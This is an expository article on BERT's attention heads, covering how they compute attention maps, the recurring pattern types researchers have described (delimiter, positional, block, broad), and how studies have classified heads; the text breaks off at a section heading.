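# Attention patterns in BERT and the heavy attention to delimiter tokens

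## BERT's inputs, attention heads and attention maps

BERT is a neural network that turns a text into vectors (lists of numbers), one for each word or word fragment. Other software can use these vectors to classify the text, find an answer in it or label its words. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced the model at Google in *BERT*. It became popular, and Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) surveyed more than 150 studies of it in *A Primer in BERTology*. BERT uses the Transformer design, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) proposed for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. In a Transformer, units called attention heads move information between the positions of a text. Each head computes an attention map, a table of numbers that records how heavily each position draws on each of the others.

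In 2019 several groups looked for regularities in BERT's attention maps and found that the maps fell into a few recurring types. They also found that many heads put most of their weight on tokens with almost no content of their own, namely the separator [SEP], the classification token [CLS], periods and commas. Researchers have been trying to explain this second finding ever since, and understanding their arguments requires some knowledge of BERT's inputs and what an attention head computes.

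### From text to vectors

BERT works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. The word "flightless", for instance, becomes "flight" and "##less", where the two hash signs mark a continuation. The preprocessing code then adds the special tokens. [CLS] goes at the very start, and a [SEP] goes after each text, so that a pair of texts A and B becomes [CLS] A [SEP] B [SEP]. One of the training examples that Devlin and colleagues give, with its hidden words restored, is:

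[CLS] the man went to the store [SEP] he bought a gallon of milk [SEP]

That makes 15 tokens, three of them special. A "sentence" in this literature can be any continuous stretch of text and is often a paragraph. For tasks with only one text per input, such as judging the sentiment of a film review, the input has the form [CLS] A [SEP], with one [SEP] instead of two.

Each token enters the network as the sum of three learned vectors, or embeddings. The token embedding depends on the vocabulary entry, the position embedding on the token's place in the sequence, and the segment embedding on whether the token belongs to segment A or B. In the example above, the two occurrences of "the" have the same token and segment embeddings and differ only in their position embeddings. The position embedding matters because attention by itself does not take word order into account.

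### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on two tasks at once, using 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia. In one, masked-word prediction, the training code picks 15% of the tokens at random and the network has to recover them from the text on both sides. The code replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with a [MASK] token, replaces 10% with a random token and leaves 10% unchanged. If it picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", the sentence may become "my dog is [MASK]" or "my dog is apple", or stay the same. Devlin and colleagues used this mixture because [MASK] never occurs once the model is in use, so a network trained only on [MASK] would later receive a different kind of input.

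The other task is next-sentence prediction. Half of the time, B follows A in the source document, and half of the time it is a random passage from elsewhere. The network predicts which is the case using only the final vector of [CLS]. [SEP] marks the boundary between A and B but has no prediction of its own.

BERT's training inputs were 128 tokens long for 90% of the steps and 512 tokens long for the rest. Several later studies also use inputs of up to 128 tokens.

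To fine-tune a pre-trained BERT, the user adds a small output layer for a particular task and trains the whole network on labelled examples, typically for two to four passes over the data. This changes all the parameters, including those that produce the attention maps, so a result about pre-trained BERT may not hold for a fine-tuned copy.

### One attention head, step by step

BERT-base is the smaller of the two original sizes and the one used in most attention studies. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 heads in total, and represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. (BERT-large has 24 layers with 16 heads each.) Every head has its own learned parameters. For a given head, let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be its layer's input vectors for the $n$ tokens.

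The head first computes three shorter vectors from each token, with 64 numbers apiece:

$$q_i = x_i W^Q + b^Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W^K + b^K, \qquad v_i = x_i W^V + b^V$$

These are the query, the key and the value. The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ come from training and stay the same for every token and input. Roughly speaking, the query of token $i$ encodes the kind of token that $i$ should draw on, the key of token $j$ encodes what kind of token $j$ is, and its value holds the content it can pass along.

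Next the head scores every pair of tokens by the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the vector length:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}}$$

Vaswani and colleagues added the divisor because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. If the components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of two 64-number vectors has variance 64. They suspected that scores of that size would leave the next step with very small gradients, which slows learning.

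That next step is the softmax, which turns the scores of token $i$ into attention weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp(s_{il})}$$

The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to token $j$, usually shortened to $i$ "attends to" $j$. In BERT, a token can attend to itself and to tokens before and after it, whereas in GPT-style models it can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

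Finally the head adds up the value vectors in these proportions and multiplies the sum by an output matrix $W^O$, which brings it back to 768 numbers. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out that one can move the output matrix inside the sum without changing the result:

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W^V + b^V)\, W^O$$

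Writing a head's output this way separates the weight $\alpha_{ij}$, which depends on both tokens, from the transformed vector $f(x_j)$, which depends on token $j$ alone. Within one input, every token that attends to a given [SEP] therefore receives the same vector, scaled by the attention weight. An attention map shows only the weights, so it can't show when a large weight on token $j$ contributes little to $y_i$ because $f(x_j)$ is very short.

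### The residual connection

The output $y_i$ does not replace the token's vector. The layer sums the outputs of its 12 heads and adds them to what was already there:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \mathrm{LN}\Big(x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{12} y_i^{(h)}\Big)$$

The bare $x_i$ in this formula is the residual connection. LN stands for layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of the vector's components, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately, followed by its own residual connection and layer normalization, and the result goes to the next layer.

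The residual connection carries a token's old vector forward, so the token loses nothing essential if a head contributes almost nothing to it. In practice, the old vector also dominates the result. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) measured the lengths of the part that comes from other tokens and the part that comes from the token itself, for each token and layer of pre-trained BERT-base. On Wikipedia text, the part from other tokens averaged 18.8% of the two lengths combined. Attention weights alone would suggest 97.1%, since tokens give little weight to themselves.

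### A head cannot give zero attention

The denominator of the softmax is the sum of all the numerators, so the attention weights from a token always sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 produce weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering all three scores by 100 leaves the weights unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Even when nothing in the input is relevant to a token, the head must therefore still distribute a total weight of 1 across the input.

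Individual weights cannot reach zero either, because an exact zero would take an infinite difference between two scores (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023, *Quantizable Transformers*). Nearly all of the weight can still go to one token if its score is far enough ahead. If the other 127 tokens in a 128-token input have equal scores, a lead of 5 gives that token a weight of about 0.54, and a lead of 10 gives it about 0.994.

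So $y_i$ is always a weighted average of the transformed vectors. A head can produce a near-zero update for a token only if the vectors that receive most of the weight are short or point in directions that cancel out. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) "disabled" heads by setting every weight to $1/L$, where $L$ is the length of the input, so even a disabled head added the plain average of all the transformed vectors to each token.

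### Reading an attention map

An attention map shows the attention weights of one head for one input, with a row for each attending token and a column for each attended token. Here is a map with invented numbers for the six-token input "[CLS] she left [SEP] why [SEP]".

| from ↓ / to → | [CLS] | she | left | [SEP] (1st) | why | [SEP] (2nd) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **[CLS]** | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
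| **she** | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| **left** | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| **[SEP] (1st)** | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| **why** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| **[SEP] (2nd)** | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

A row shows how much each token contributes to one token's output. The row for "left" has 0.70 under "she", so in this head the verb's output comes mostly from its subject. The reverse does not hold, since the row for "she" has only 0.05 under "left".

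Each column shows how much attention a token receives, and its weights need not sum to a fixed value. The column for "why" sums to 0.28 and the one for the first [SEP] to 2.29. Dividing a column's sum by the number of rows gives the average weight the token receives, which is 0.38 for the first [SEP] and 0.32 for the second, or 0.70 for the pair. In a plot where darker cells mean larger weights, the two [SEP] columns would be dark vertical stripes with a gap at the row for "left".

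Studies differ in how they reduce a column to one number. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, report attention to [SEP] as a token type, counting both occurrences. Kovaleva and colleagues also average over the rows, but they describe taking the maximum when a type occurs more than once. On the invented map, the first method would give 0.70 and the second 0.38 for the same head.

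Some authors draw lines instead of a grid. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) describes a viewer that lists the attending tokens on the left and the attended tokens on the right, and joins them with heavier lines for larger attention weights. Such pictures are easy to read, but Rogers and colleagues warn that they are also easy to cherry-pick. A single 128-token input gives BERT-base 144 maps of 16,384 weights each, about 2.4 million numbers in total. Averages over many inputs are better evidence than single maps, because an author can find an example of almost any pattern among that many weights.

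### How much attention would be expected by chance

A weight of 0.05 on [SEP] may be a lot or a little, depending on the input. The natural yardstick is a head that spreads its attention evenly and gives each of the $n$ tokens a weight of $1/n$. In a 128-token input with two [SEP] tokens, the pair would then receive

$$\frac{2}{128} = \frac{1}{64} \approx 1.6\%$$

of the attention. Clark and colleagues compare their measurements with this figure. For the single [CLS] token the baseline is 1/128, or about 0.8%.

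Periods and commas need a separate calculation because their number varies from text to text. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) used 992 Wikipedia sequences averaging 122 tokens. Based on their token counts, periods and commas would together receive 8.4% of attention if it were spread evenly across all tokens. That baseline is about five times that of [SEP], so the same measured share would be much less remarkable for periods and commas.

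The baseline also rises as inputs get shorter. Sentence pairs from MNLI, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows logically from another, average 39 tokens, so the even share for their two [SEP] tokens is about 5%. Film reviews from the SST-2 dataset average 25 tokens and have one [SEP], so the even share is 4%. A head with 5% of its attention on [SEP] would be at three times the baseline on Wikipedia segments and at the baseline on MNLI.

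### Differences between papers in model and numbering

Google released BERT-base in a cased version, which keeps capital letters, and an uncased version, which converts text to lower case. The two were trained separately, so heads with the same number in each have no particular relation. Kovaleva and colleagues, Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), and Bondarenko and colleagues used the uncased model, and the BERT illustrations in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) also show it. Clark and colleagues say only that they used the English base-sized model. They remark that the uncased model shows a similar pattern, which implies that their main results come from the cased one, but the example commands in their code repository, *attention analysis*, load the uncased model.

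Papers also differ in how they number layers and heads. Clark and colleagues write 8-10 for head 10 of layer 8. Kovaleva and colleagues mention "head 12 in the second layer", so they must count from 1. A figure of GPT-2 in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* leaves out layers and heads 6–11, so its count starts at 0. Bondarenko and colleagues count layers and heads from 1 but the 768 components of a token's vector from 0. Each head handles 64 consecutive components, so their component 180 falls in the block from 128 to 191, which belongs to head 3 by their count and would be head 2 in a paper that starts from 0.

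## The recurring pattern types and how a head produces them

In early 2019 Vig, in *Deconstructing BERT*, described six attention patterns that he had found by browsing the heads of pre-trained BERT-base (uncased) with a visualization tool. He illustrated them on the sentence pair "I went to the store." and "At the store, I bought fresh strawberries.", with one example head per pattern:

1. Nearly all attention goes to the next token.
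2. Much of it goes to the previous token, and some leaks to other tokens, especially [SEP].
3. Attention goes to identical or related words, including the token itself. "Store" attends to both occurrences of "store".
4. Attention goes to identical or related words in the other sentence only.
5. Attention goes to other words that help predict the token. "Straw" and "##berries" attend mostly to each other.
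6. Most attention goes to [CLS] or [SEP].

Vig compared interpreting attention visualizations to a Rorschach test and called his interpretations preliminary. Later studies kept the neighbour and delimiter patterns as categories but classified the other patterns differently.

### The published taxonomies

Kovaleva and colleagues inspected attention maps from pre-trained and fine-tuned BERT-base and identified five classes, citing Vig's post as an earlier observation of the same kind. The vertical class covers attention mainly to [CLS] and [SEP], the diagonal class covers attention to the previous or next token, and the vertical+diagonal class mixes the two. The block class covers attention within a sentence when the input has two. The heterogeneous class includes all remaining maps, which vary with the input and have no distinct structure, so every map gets exactly one label.

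Clark and colleagues measured how heads behave instead of classifying their attention patterns by shape. They describe heads that attend to a fixed offset, to delimiters, or broadly over the whole input. Their description has no block class, and they tested separately for heads that follow grammar.

In *How Far Does BERT Look At*, Guan, Leng and Li (2020) studied the 384 heads of a BERT-large model fine-tuned for question answering. They named three basic shapes: dense (attention spread widely), vertical and diagonal. But when they grouped the heads by how far their attention reaches, they got four groups, because many heads combine the dense and vertical shapes.

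Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, define four roles by the tokens a head should favour. A local head favours tokens within about two positions, a syntactic head favours grammatically related tokens, a block head favours tokens of the same sentence, and a delimiter head favours [CLS] and [SEP]. They used a BERT-base model that they had pre-trained and then fine-tuned on four tasks. Unlike Kovaleva and colleagues, they let one head have several roles.

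| Where the attention goes | Vig | Kovaleva and colleagues | Clark and colleagues | Guan and colleagues | Pande and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring tokens | patterns 1 and 2 | diagonal | fixed offset | diagonal | local |
| Delimiters | pattern 6 | vertical | delimiter | vertical | delimiter |
| Neighbours and delimiters | no class | vertical+diagonal | no class | mostly diagonal | local and delimiter |
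| The token's own sentence | "bag of words", added later | block | no class | no class | block |
| Widely over the input | no class | heterogeneous, as the residual | broad | dense | no class |
| Widely, plus delimiters | no class | no class | no class | dense&vertical | no class |
| Words related by content or grammar | patterns 3 to 5 | heterogeneous | tested separately | no class | syntactic |

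The matches are approximate, and "block" is the least consistent label. Kovaleva and colleagues require only that attention stays within the sentence. Vig's "bag of words" pattern, the nearest equivalent, also requires nearly equal weights over the whole sentence. A head in which each verb attends only to its own subject, within the same sentence, fits the wording of the looser definition, but its map looks nothing like a filled square.

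A head's label also depends on the input. Pande and colleagues found block heads on all three of their sentence-pair tasks and none on SST-2, where each input is a single sentence. The heads may behave the same way on SST-2 without being labeled block heads, since a single-sentence input has no other sentence to exclude.

The meaning of "diagonal" varies in a similar way. Clark and colleagues measured attention to the token exactly one position away, while Guan and colleagues add up attention in windows one-sixteenth of the input long, on both sides of the token. In a 128-token input, the nearest window reaches about eight positions in each direction, so a head that always looks three tokens back could count as diagonal for Guan and colleagues but not as a previous-token head for Clark and colleagues. Guan and colleagues also define the vertical group more broadly, counting commas and periods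 as special tokens along with [CLS] and [SEP].

Studies also use different thresholds. According to Pande and colleagues, Voita and colleagues (2019), who studied translation models, called a head positional if an adjacent token received its largest weight in at least 90% of cases. Clark and colleagues instead report heads whose average weight on the neighbour exceeds 50%. A head that always gives the previous token 0.3 and every other token less would meet only the first criterion, while a head that gives the previous token 0.99 in 60% of cases and zero otherwise would meet only the second.

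### Which part of the score makes which pattern

In *Deconstructing BERT, Part 2*, Vig extended his tool to show how these maps arise. It displays the 64 components of each query and key, which he calls neurons, and the products of matching components, so a user can see which ones are responsible for a high score.

Some algebra helps in reading these pictures. Bonino, Ghione and Cirrincione (2025), in *The Geometry of BERT*, multiply out the dot product of query and key. With the matrices and offsets defined earlier, and each $x$ as a row vector, this gives

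$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i W^Q (W^K)^\top x_j^\top + b^Q (W^K)^\top x_j^\top + x_i W^Q (b^K)^\top + b^Q (b^K)^\top$$

The last two terms do not involve the attended token $j$. They raise or lower all of token $i$'s scores by the same amount, so they cancel in the softmax. The term with $b^Q$ and $x_j$ depends only on the attended token, so it adds the same amount to that token's score whichever token is attending. If this term outweighs the rest, every row of the map is the same, which is a vertical pattern. Diagonal and block patterns require the term that contains both $x_i$ and $x_j$, because different tokens attend to different places in them.

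### Vertical maps

Vig's example of a delimiter head is layer 7, head 3 of BERT-base (he counts from 0). In this head, the keys of both [SEP] tokens have a few large positive or negative components, while most are near zero. The queries of the other words tend to match the [SEP] keys on those few components. Vig concludes that a small set of "[SEP]-matching neurons" produces the pattern.

One component would be enough in principle. Suppose it equals 6 in every query and 8 in both [SEP] keys, and nothing else contributes. The dot product is then 48, and the score after division by 8 is 6. In a 128-token input where the other 126 tokens score 0, the two [SEP] tokens together receive

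$$\frac{2e^6}{2e^6 + 126} \approx 0.86$$

of every token's attention. The shared part of the queries could come from the offset $b^Q$ or from something that all the input vectors have in common, and the pictures don't distinguish the two.

The effect on the output follows directly. In a pure vertical map, the weight on token $j$ is some fixed number $a_j$, whichever token is attending. The head's output is therefore

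$$y_i = \sum_j a_j f(x_j) = c$$

with the same vector $c$ for every token $i$. If all the weight is on one [SEP], $c$ is simply $f(x_{\text{SEP}})$. Adding $c$ to every token leaves the differences between tokens unchanged, since $(x_i + c) - (x_l + c) = x_i - x_l$. Layer normalization then rescales each token separately, so the differences do change a little afterwards. A purely vertical head can pass one message to the whole input, but it cannot give the verb anything that the noun does not also get.

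Vig suggested that delimiter heads use this to spread sentence-level information to individual words. For that to work, $c$ would have to carry sentence-level information, and the attention map alone cannot show whether it does.

Chen, Trabelsi and colleagues (2020), in *Table Search Using a Deep Contextualized Language Model*, fine-tuned BERT-large (cased) to match search queries with tables. Their inputs contained many separators, with a [SEP] after the query, after each caption or title, and after each selected piece of the table. In the attention maps of one randomly chosen test example, they found all five classes of Kovaleva and colleagues, along with two shapes that the classes do not describe: grids and scattered small blocks.

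The grids appear because the [SEP] tokens within an input have similar vectors. Tokens with nearly the same vector have nearly the same query and key, so they produce nearly identical rows and columns. Chen and colleagues compared the [SEP] vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The least similar pair had a similarity of 0.78 in the first layer and close to 1 in the higher layers. In the lower layers, where the vectors still differ, [SEP] tokens can attend to different tokens within one head. In head 1 of the fourth layer, for instance, the first [SEP] attended mainly to itself and the others mainly to [CLS].

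### Block maps

In Vig's example, layer 0, head 0 of BERT-base spreads each token's attention almost evenly over the token's own sentence. He found that two to four components of the query and key vectors dominate the head's attention scores. When the query and key come from the same sentence, their values in these components tend to have the same sign, so the products are positive. When they come from different sentences, the signs tend to be opposite and the products strongly negative.

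The sign can come from the segment embedding. Suppose one component is +4 in all queries and keys of segment A and −4 in all those of segment B. Two tokens of the same segment then have a product of 16 and a score of 2, and two tokens of different segments have a score of −2. With segments of equal length, this difference of 4 keeps about 98% of a token's attention within its own segment. If nothing else affects the scores, the head weights all tokens of that segment equally.

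Pande and colleagues found that block heads were common in the first layer on all three sentence-pair tasks, while their presence in later layers varied by task. The first-layer result fits with segment information being available from the start.

For a token in a sentence $S$ with $|S|$ tokens, a uniform block map produces

$$y_i = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{j \in S} f(x_j) = f(\bar{x}_S)$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of the sentence's input vectors. The second equality holds because $f$ only multiplies by matrices and adds a fixed offset, so averaging before or after it makes no difference. Each token of the sentence receives the same vector, and tokens of the other sentence receive a different one.

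Vig compares this average to a bag-of-words model, which represents a text by its words without their order. The comparison isn't exact, since each input vector also includes a position embedding, but most of the order is lost because the average doesn't preserve which word was at which position. The output of a block map with unequal weights isn't as simple, since its rows can differ within a sentence.

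### Diagonal maps

A next-token head has a harder matching problem because each query must match only the key at the next position, across up to 512 positions. In Vig's example (layer 2, head 0), many components contribute to the high score, and different ones are active at different positions. He attributes this to the position embeddings, which can pass through the layers into queries and keys.

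A few components would do poorly. With two, one could place the 512 keys at equal steps around a circle and point each query at the next position's key, but adjacent keys would be only 0.7 degrees apart. For the correct key to score 5 higher than its neighbours, queries and keys would each have to be about 730 units long.

Suppose instead that each position's key is a random pattern of +1 and −1 over all 64 components, and that each query is identical to the next position's key. The matching pair has a dot product of 64 and a score of 8, while the other scores scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. In a 128-token input, the next token typically gets about 93% of the attention, even though the vectors are only 8 units long. BERT's learned vectors are surely less tidy than this, but the calculation shows why using many components helps.

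The queries must also differ from position to position, although some heads favour nearby tokens without this. Vig (2019), in *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, shows a GPT-2 head whose attention fades with distance even though its queries are nearly identical, except the first token's. This can work in GPT-2 because tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. If later keys score higher, each token gives most weight to the latest positions it can attend to, which are the closest. In BERT, identical queries would produce a vertical map.

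A pure next-token map gives

$$y_i = f(x_{i+1})$$

so each token receives a transformed copy of its neighbour. Unlike a vertical head, this one gives different tokens different updates. The pattern breaks down at sentence boundaries. In Vig's example most of the attention from [SEP] goes to [CLS] instead of the following token.

A head with a vertical+diagonal map combines the outputs of the two patterns. If it gives a share $\lambda$ of its attention to the next token and the rest to one [SEP], then $y_i = \lambda f(x_{i+1}) + (1-\lambda) f(x_{\text{SEP}})$. If the [SEP] contribution is small, the head still copies the next token but more weakly, in proportion to $\lambda$, which can differ between tokens.

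Clark and colleagues counted the strongly positional heads in BERT-base, using 1,000 random Wikipedia segments of at most 128 tokens. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, give more than 50% of their attention to the previous token on average. Five heads, one each in layers 1, 3 and 6 and two in layer 2, give more than 50% to the next token. If attention were spread evenly, each token would get about 0.8%. Only these nine of the 144 heads are so strongly positional. Most heads put little attention on the current token.

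Stacking such heads moves information further. The next-token heads alone can move information from a token at most four positions towards the start of the text, one in each of layers 1, 2, 3 and 6. Layer 2 has two of these heads, but they work in parallel and so provide only one step. The previous-token heads can likewise move information at most four positions towards the end. Vig first compared the patterns to recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and can carry information across all of it in a single pass. In his second post, he considered them closer to convolutional networks, which combine nearby positions. The short reach of these heads supports the second comparison.

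### Broad maps and their entropy

A head can produce a broad attention map with little structure in its queries and keys. If all of a token's scores are about equal, its attention weights are too, and Pande and colleagues note that a randomly initialized head already spreads its attention roughly evenly. Evenly spread attention in a trained head is therefore weak evidence that the head has learned something specific.

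Clark and colleagues found very broad heads especially in the lower layers. These typically give at most 10% of their attention to any single word, and their output is roughly an average of the whole input. To measure breadth they used entropy:

$$H_i = -\sum_j \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij}$$

With the natural logarithm, entropy is in nats. It is 0 if all the weight is on one token and $\ln m$ if the weight is spread evenly over $m$ tokens, so one can read $e^{H_i}$ as an effective number of attended tokens. A row in which no weight exceeds 10% has an entropy of at least $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, which corresponds to at least ten effective tokens. The maximum entropy for a 128-token input is $\ln 128 \approx 4.85$.

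Clark and colleagues also computed the entropy of attention from [CLS] alone. In most layers it was close to the average over all tokens, but in the last layer it reached 3.89 nats. This is as broad as attention spread evenly over about 49 tokens ($e^{3.89} \approx 49$), or 38% of a full 128-token segment. They attribute this to next-sentence prediction, for which [CLS] would benefit from gathering information from the whole input.

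[CLS] can attend broadly and still put much of its weight on one token, so the figure of 49 should not be read as a count of equally important tokens. The figure comes from an average, and very different rows can have the same entropy. In a 128-token input, a row with an entropy of 3.89 could have as much as a third of its weight on a single token if the rest were spread evenly.

Entropy also does not distinguish broad maps from uniform block maps. A head that spreads its attention evenly over half of a 128-token input has an entropy of $\ln 64 \approx 4.16$, only 0.69 below the maximum. Vig's layer 0, head 0 would count as broad by this measure, even though its attention pattern depends on the sentence boundary.

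### Maps that depend on the words

The remaining patterns depend on what the tokens are, so the queries and keys must carry information about the words. A head could match identical words simply by producing a query for each word that resembles the key for the same word. To restrict the match to the other sentence, it could add the segment signal from the block pattern with the sign reversed.

Two studies describe the same head of this kind. In *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, layer 3, head 0 of BERT-base has a cross-hatched attention map that links the two input sentences. Kovaleva and colleagues, who count from 1 rather than 0, call it "head 1 in the fourth layer". In their models fine-tuned to judge similarity and entailment, it gives high weights to words that occur in both sentences. The head already links the sentences before fine-tuning, which matches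 Vig's fourth pattern, but the only label that fits it in the five-class scheme is heterogeneous.

Kovaleva and colleagues thought the heterogeneous class was the most likely to contain linguistically meaningful attention, and Rogers and colleagues also single it out as potentially interpretable. But when Kovaleva and colleagues looked for heads that link verbs to subjects or nouns to pronouns, their candidates turned out to have diagonal maps. Related words in English are often adjacent, so a head that follows grammar and a head that follows position can produce very similar maps.

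Comparing a head with a fixed-offset rule can separate some of these cases. Clark and colleagues took the word a head attended to most as its guess at a grammatical relation and scored the guesses on parsed newspaper text. For direct objects, head 8-10 found the right verb 86.8% of the time. Always picking the word two positions to the left was right 40.0% of the time, so that head cannot be merely positional. For nouns that modify other nouns, as in "stone wall", the best head scored 70.4%, but always picking the next word scored 70.2%, so the head's accuracy is almost no evidence of whether it follows grammar.

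Pande and colleagues found the same overlap using their own role definitions. Across the four tasks, an average of 71% of syntactic heads were also local. Kovaleva and colleagues assigned each map to only one class, which hides this overlap and makes the size of the heterogeneous class a poor measure of how many heads track grammar.

### Patterns as gates

Bonino and colleagues have tried to turn the pattern types into a small mathematical theory. They replace each map with an idealized version in which the entries in the pattern share their row's weight equally and all other entries in that row are zero. Rows without a pattern are uniform. They then compute the outputs and name each type. A vertical map is a "directional gate", attention to earlier or later tokens gives a "backward" or "forward contextual gate", a uniform square is a "cluster head", and a map that is uniform everywhere is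 a "closed gate". They use "diagonal" in yet another sense, to mean each token attending to itself, and call this an "open gate".

The algebra is sound and agrees with the outputs derived above. It also extends to mixed maps, which are reportedly the most common case. Because a head's output is a weighted sum, one can split a map into simpler patterns, compute the output of each and add the results.

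The names of the gates are harder to defend, because whether a head is open or closed in practice depends on the lengths and directions of the transformed vectors, which the idealized maps leave out. A closed gate has a uniform map, which still adds the average of all the transformed vectors to every token, and that average changes with the input. Bonino et al. hold that a closed gate conveys no useful information and that the residual connection carries the token's information instead, while both Vig and Clark et al. read the same kind of output as a summary of the text. A directional gate passes on almost nothing if the attended token's transformed vector is close to zero.

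Bonino and colleagues also take their examples from an unusual model, a BERT-base fine-tuned to identify variants of the SARS-CoV-2 virus, with twelve-letter pieces of its RNA as tokens. In one of the model's heads, tokens attend mainly to themselves, whereas Clark and colleagues found little attention to the current token in most heads of English BERT. Bonino and colleagues also conclude from the entropy of the maps that the lower layers have the most distinct patterns, but in English BERT the lower layers contain the broadest heads. The gates are a convenient notation for what a given map would do to its inputs, but they are not yet evidence about how BERT's heads process English.

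## Sorting heads by type, and whether type predicts importance

Researchers first described the pattern types informally, from looking at maps. To find out how common each type is, they needed a consistent way to label thousands of maps or heads. Kovaleva and colleagues sorted maps by how they look, Clark and colleagues compared heads with each other, and Pande and colleagues measured how much attention lands on a chosen set of tokens. Other experiments removed or altered heads to see which ones a model needs. Comparing those results with the type labels can show whether a head's type predicts its importance.

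### A classifier for attention maps

Kovaleva and colleagues treated attention maps as images and trained a classifier to sort them into the team's five classes. They ran random examples from several tasks through BERT-base models fine-tuned on those tasks, then labelled about 400 of the resulting maps by hand as training data. Vertical maps made up 30% of this sample. The classifier, a convolutional network with eight convolutional layers, reached an F1 score of 0.86. (F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect.) They then applied it to up to 1,000 validation examples from each of seven tasks in GLUE, a collection of English-language tests.

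The estimated share of heterogeneous maps ranged from 32% on MRPC to 61% on QQP. Kovaleva and colleagues call this an upper bound on the share of heads that could capture meaningful structure beyond adjacency and separators. The heterogeneous class holds the maps that fit no other type, so they may follow grammar or match repeated words, but they may also vary between inputs for reasons unrelated to language. The share of heads that capture linguistic structure could therefore be far below 61%.

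It could also be higher than the heterogeneous share suggests, because some linguistic heads fall into other classes. For example, head 8-10 links direct objects to their verbs, but Clark and colleagues found that words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP] in this head. Its map for a typical sentence would have a strong [SEP] stripe and only a few cells that show the grammatical relation, so "vertical" would be a likely label. The upper bound is only reliable if few heads behave like this.

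The labels are another source of error. Kovaleva and colleagues give no figure for agreement between annotators, and they report the F1 score on the annotated maps without describing a held-out set, so the classifier may do worse on new maps. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, trained a smaller, six-layer network on the same 400 maps and got an F1 of 0.81. Errors of this size can distort the percentages. If a classifier missed 15% of heterogeneous maps and wrongly labeled 15% of the others as heterogeneous, a true share of 20% would be estimated as 29%, and a true share of 70% as 64%.

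The dependence on the task is harder to explain. MRPC and QQP both ask whether two texts are paraphrases, so different linguistic demands are unlikely to explain a gap of 29 percentage points. Fine-tuning also seems an unlikely cause, because Prasanna and colleagues found that the mix of classes changed little between pre-trained and fine-tuned BERT. The inputs are a more likely cause, since QQP's questions are usually shorter than MRPC's sentences and an image classifier may well react to the size of the attention map.

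The percentages are also of maps, not heads, so a figure of 61% could mean that 61% of heads always produce heterogeneous maps, or that every head does so on 61% of inputs.

### Distances between heads

Clark and colleagues avoided labels by comparing the heads of pre-trained BERT-base directly. For each of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads, they added up the differences between the two heads' attention over all tokens in their data:

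$$d(a, b) = \sum_{i} \mathrm{JS}\big(\alpha_i^{(a)}, \alpha_i^{(b)}\big)$$

Here $\alpha_i^{(a)}$ is the row of weights that token $i$ gives in head $a$. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j P_j \ln\frac{P_j}{M_j} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j Q_j \ln\frac{Q_j}{M_j}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

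The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 if the two rows are identical and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ if they have no attended token in common. Clark and colleagues then used multidimensional scaling to place the 144 heads on a plane so that the distances between points matched these values as closely as possible.

The plot showed several clear clusters, many of which matched behaviours the researchers had already identified by other means. Heads from the same layer were often close together. This similarity surprised them, because others had improved translation models by encouraging heads to differ. They suggest that attention dropout, which randomly sets some attention weights to zero during training, may have led BERT to learn redundant heads.

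The distance measures similarity differently from the five classes. A previous-token head and a next-token head are both diagonal, but they are as far apart as two heads can be because they attend to different tokens. Two vertical heads are equally far apart if one attends only to the first [SEP] and the other only to the second.

Heavy attention to a shared token can make two heads look similar even when the rest of their attention differs. Suppose two heads each give 0.9 of their attention to the same [SEP] and the remaining 0.1 to different words. Their divergence is $0.1 \ln 2 \approx 0.07$, a tenth of the maximum. Since attention to delimiters varies with depth, heads in the same layer may be close partly because they favor the same delimiter. The clusters are good evidence that many heads have similar attention maps, but weaker evidence that these heads do the same job.

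### Role scores and hypothesis tests

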